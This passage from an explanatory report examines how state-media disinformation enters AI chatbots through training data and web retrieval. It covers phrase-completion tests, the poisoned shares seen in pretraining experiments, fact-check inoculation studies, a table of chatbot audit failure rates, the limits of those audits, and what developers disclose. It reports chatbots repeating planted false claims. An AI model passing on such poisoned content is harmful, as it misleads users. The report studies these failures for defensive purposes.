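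To investigate the cause, the researchers looked at China and found state-produced news in Chinese training datasets. According to Good Authority, the link is hard to prove because commercial developers are secretive, and none of the team's studies was conclusive on its own. The team also tested whether models could complete phrases from state media after seeing the first half. A model without web search can complete distinctive wording only if it has learned it or can guess it, so correct completions are useful evidence of training. In a later blog post at solomonmg, one of the team reports that newer models complete such phrases more often than those in the paper.

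The results show that coordinated text reaches models through training and may influence the tone of their answers. Because a model can complete a phrase without believing it, the results don't establish that any model came to believe a particular false claim.

State media may have more influence in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, finds that they make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. That figure covers text on all subjects, so the share of political text could be much higher. For comparison, the poisoned share in most pretraining experiments was 0.1% or less.

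Corrections can also reach models through training. Wack and colleagues, in *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, collected 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication 81% of the time and repeated it 3% of the time. In the other 16% of cases, a user couldn't have told from the answer whether the claim was true.

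The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checker had debunked and 76% of the rest. When a fact-check was old enough to be in a model's training data, the model tended to use the same vocabulary, which suggests that it had learned the correction. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. Fact-checkers also tend to choose prominent stories, which other media may have corrected too, so the 17-point difference probably overstates the effect of a fact-check alone. Still, the result supports the argument that gaps in reliable coverage leave models more exposed to false claims.

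### What the audits cannot show

The table compares the failure rates in the main chatbot audits. NPR counted an answer as a failure if the chatbot didn't challenge the false story. The other auditors counted answers that repeated or supported it.

| Audit | Chatbots | Claims | Answers | Failure rate | Route of the false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, Pravda claims | 10 | 15 | 450 | 34% | Retrieval in some cases, otherwise unclear |
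| Marchl and colleagues | 1 | 20 | 60 | 15% | Mainly retrieval |
| NPR and NewsGuard | 6 | 30 | 180 | 7% | Probably retrieval or the question's premise |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | 13 | 416 | 5% | Retrieval in some cases, otherwise unclear |
| Wack and colleagues | 4 | 63 | 2,268 | 3% | Unclear |

Averaging these rates or reading them as a trend would be a mistake because the audits differed in their claims, prompts, chatbots and scoring. A large number of answers can also make a result look more precise than it is. Alyukov and colleagues collected 32 answers to each prompt, but for three of the four chatbots, repeating a prompt changed the verdict only 3–4% of the time. Their 416 answers are therefore much stronger evidence of how the chatbots handle the 13 prompts tested than of how they handle Russian disinformation in general.

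Audits also can't measure what share of planted claims succeed. Auditors usually start from falsehoods that have already spread, and journalists are more likely to report a successful stunt than a failed one. In NewsGuard's audit, chatbots cited 92 of the millions of articles that the Pravda network published, but nobody asked the chatbots about most of the others. Some planted claims may also have succeeded on subjects that no auditor has thought to test.

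Separating the effects of training from those of retrieval would require a different audit design. An auditor could ask the same model about the same planted claims with web search on and off, and also ask about similar false claims that nobody has published. Suppose the model accepted 20% of the planted claims with search on, 5% with search off, and 4% of the unpublished claims with search off. Search would account for 15 percentage points, training for about one, and guessing or accepting the question's premise for the remaining four. This comparison is possible only if the developer lets users turn search off and the auditor can be sure that the model stays the same.

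An audit's results may not hold after an update. Developers can change the model, the search index or the list of blocked sites without telling anyone, and the index also changes as people publish new pages. Publicity can alter the results too. Marc Faddoul, who directs the nonprofit AI Forensics, told Marchl and colleagues that articles exposing the Pravda network may have raised its sites in search rankings by linking to them. Most of the models tested in the 2025 audits are also several generations old.

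No audit shows how often real users encounter these claims. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies should publish aggregated data about the questions people ask. A 34% failure rate on questions that almost nobody asks could do less harm than a 1% rate on common medical questions.

### What developers disclose

Companies have said little publicly about how they check whether their training or search data are true. Microsoft told NPR that its AI answers are grounded in search results and that users should check the sources. Grounding, like a high faithfulness score, gives no protection if the retrieved pages are false.

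The French newspaper Les Echos found that Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims about France and the Macrons 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. In response, Mistral pointed to the difference between assistants with and without web search, according to Euronews. This is only a partial explanation because it doesn't cover how the search tool determines which sites to treat as reliable.

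Anthropic asked Marchl and colleagues about their methods but hadn't answered their questions about Claude's sources by the time they published. The previous month, the company had acknowledged and fixed faults in three other Claude products, in a statement that didn't mention the consumer chatbot. Faddoul criticised the "opacity" of how chatbots select their sources.

Google's Gemini sometimes refused the biased and malicious prompts in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, so it evidently has some safeguard for sensitive subjects. But a refusal based on a prompt's wording wouldn't stop a false claim from appearing in the answer to a neutral question. Maristany de las Casas notes that Gemini gave less consistent access to its sources than ChatGPT or Grok.

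Open projects such as Olmo 3 and TildeOpen LLM disclose how they filter their training data, so outsiders can examine the filters and test them with known falsehoods. The public has no comparable account for the commercial chatbots in these audits of which sites the developers exclude, whether they use reliability ratings, or how they handle false claims already in the training data.
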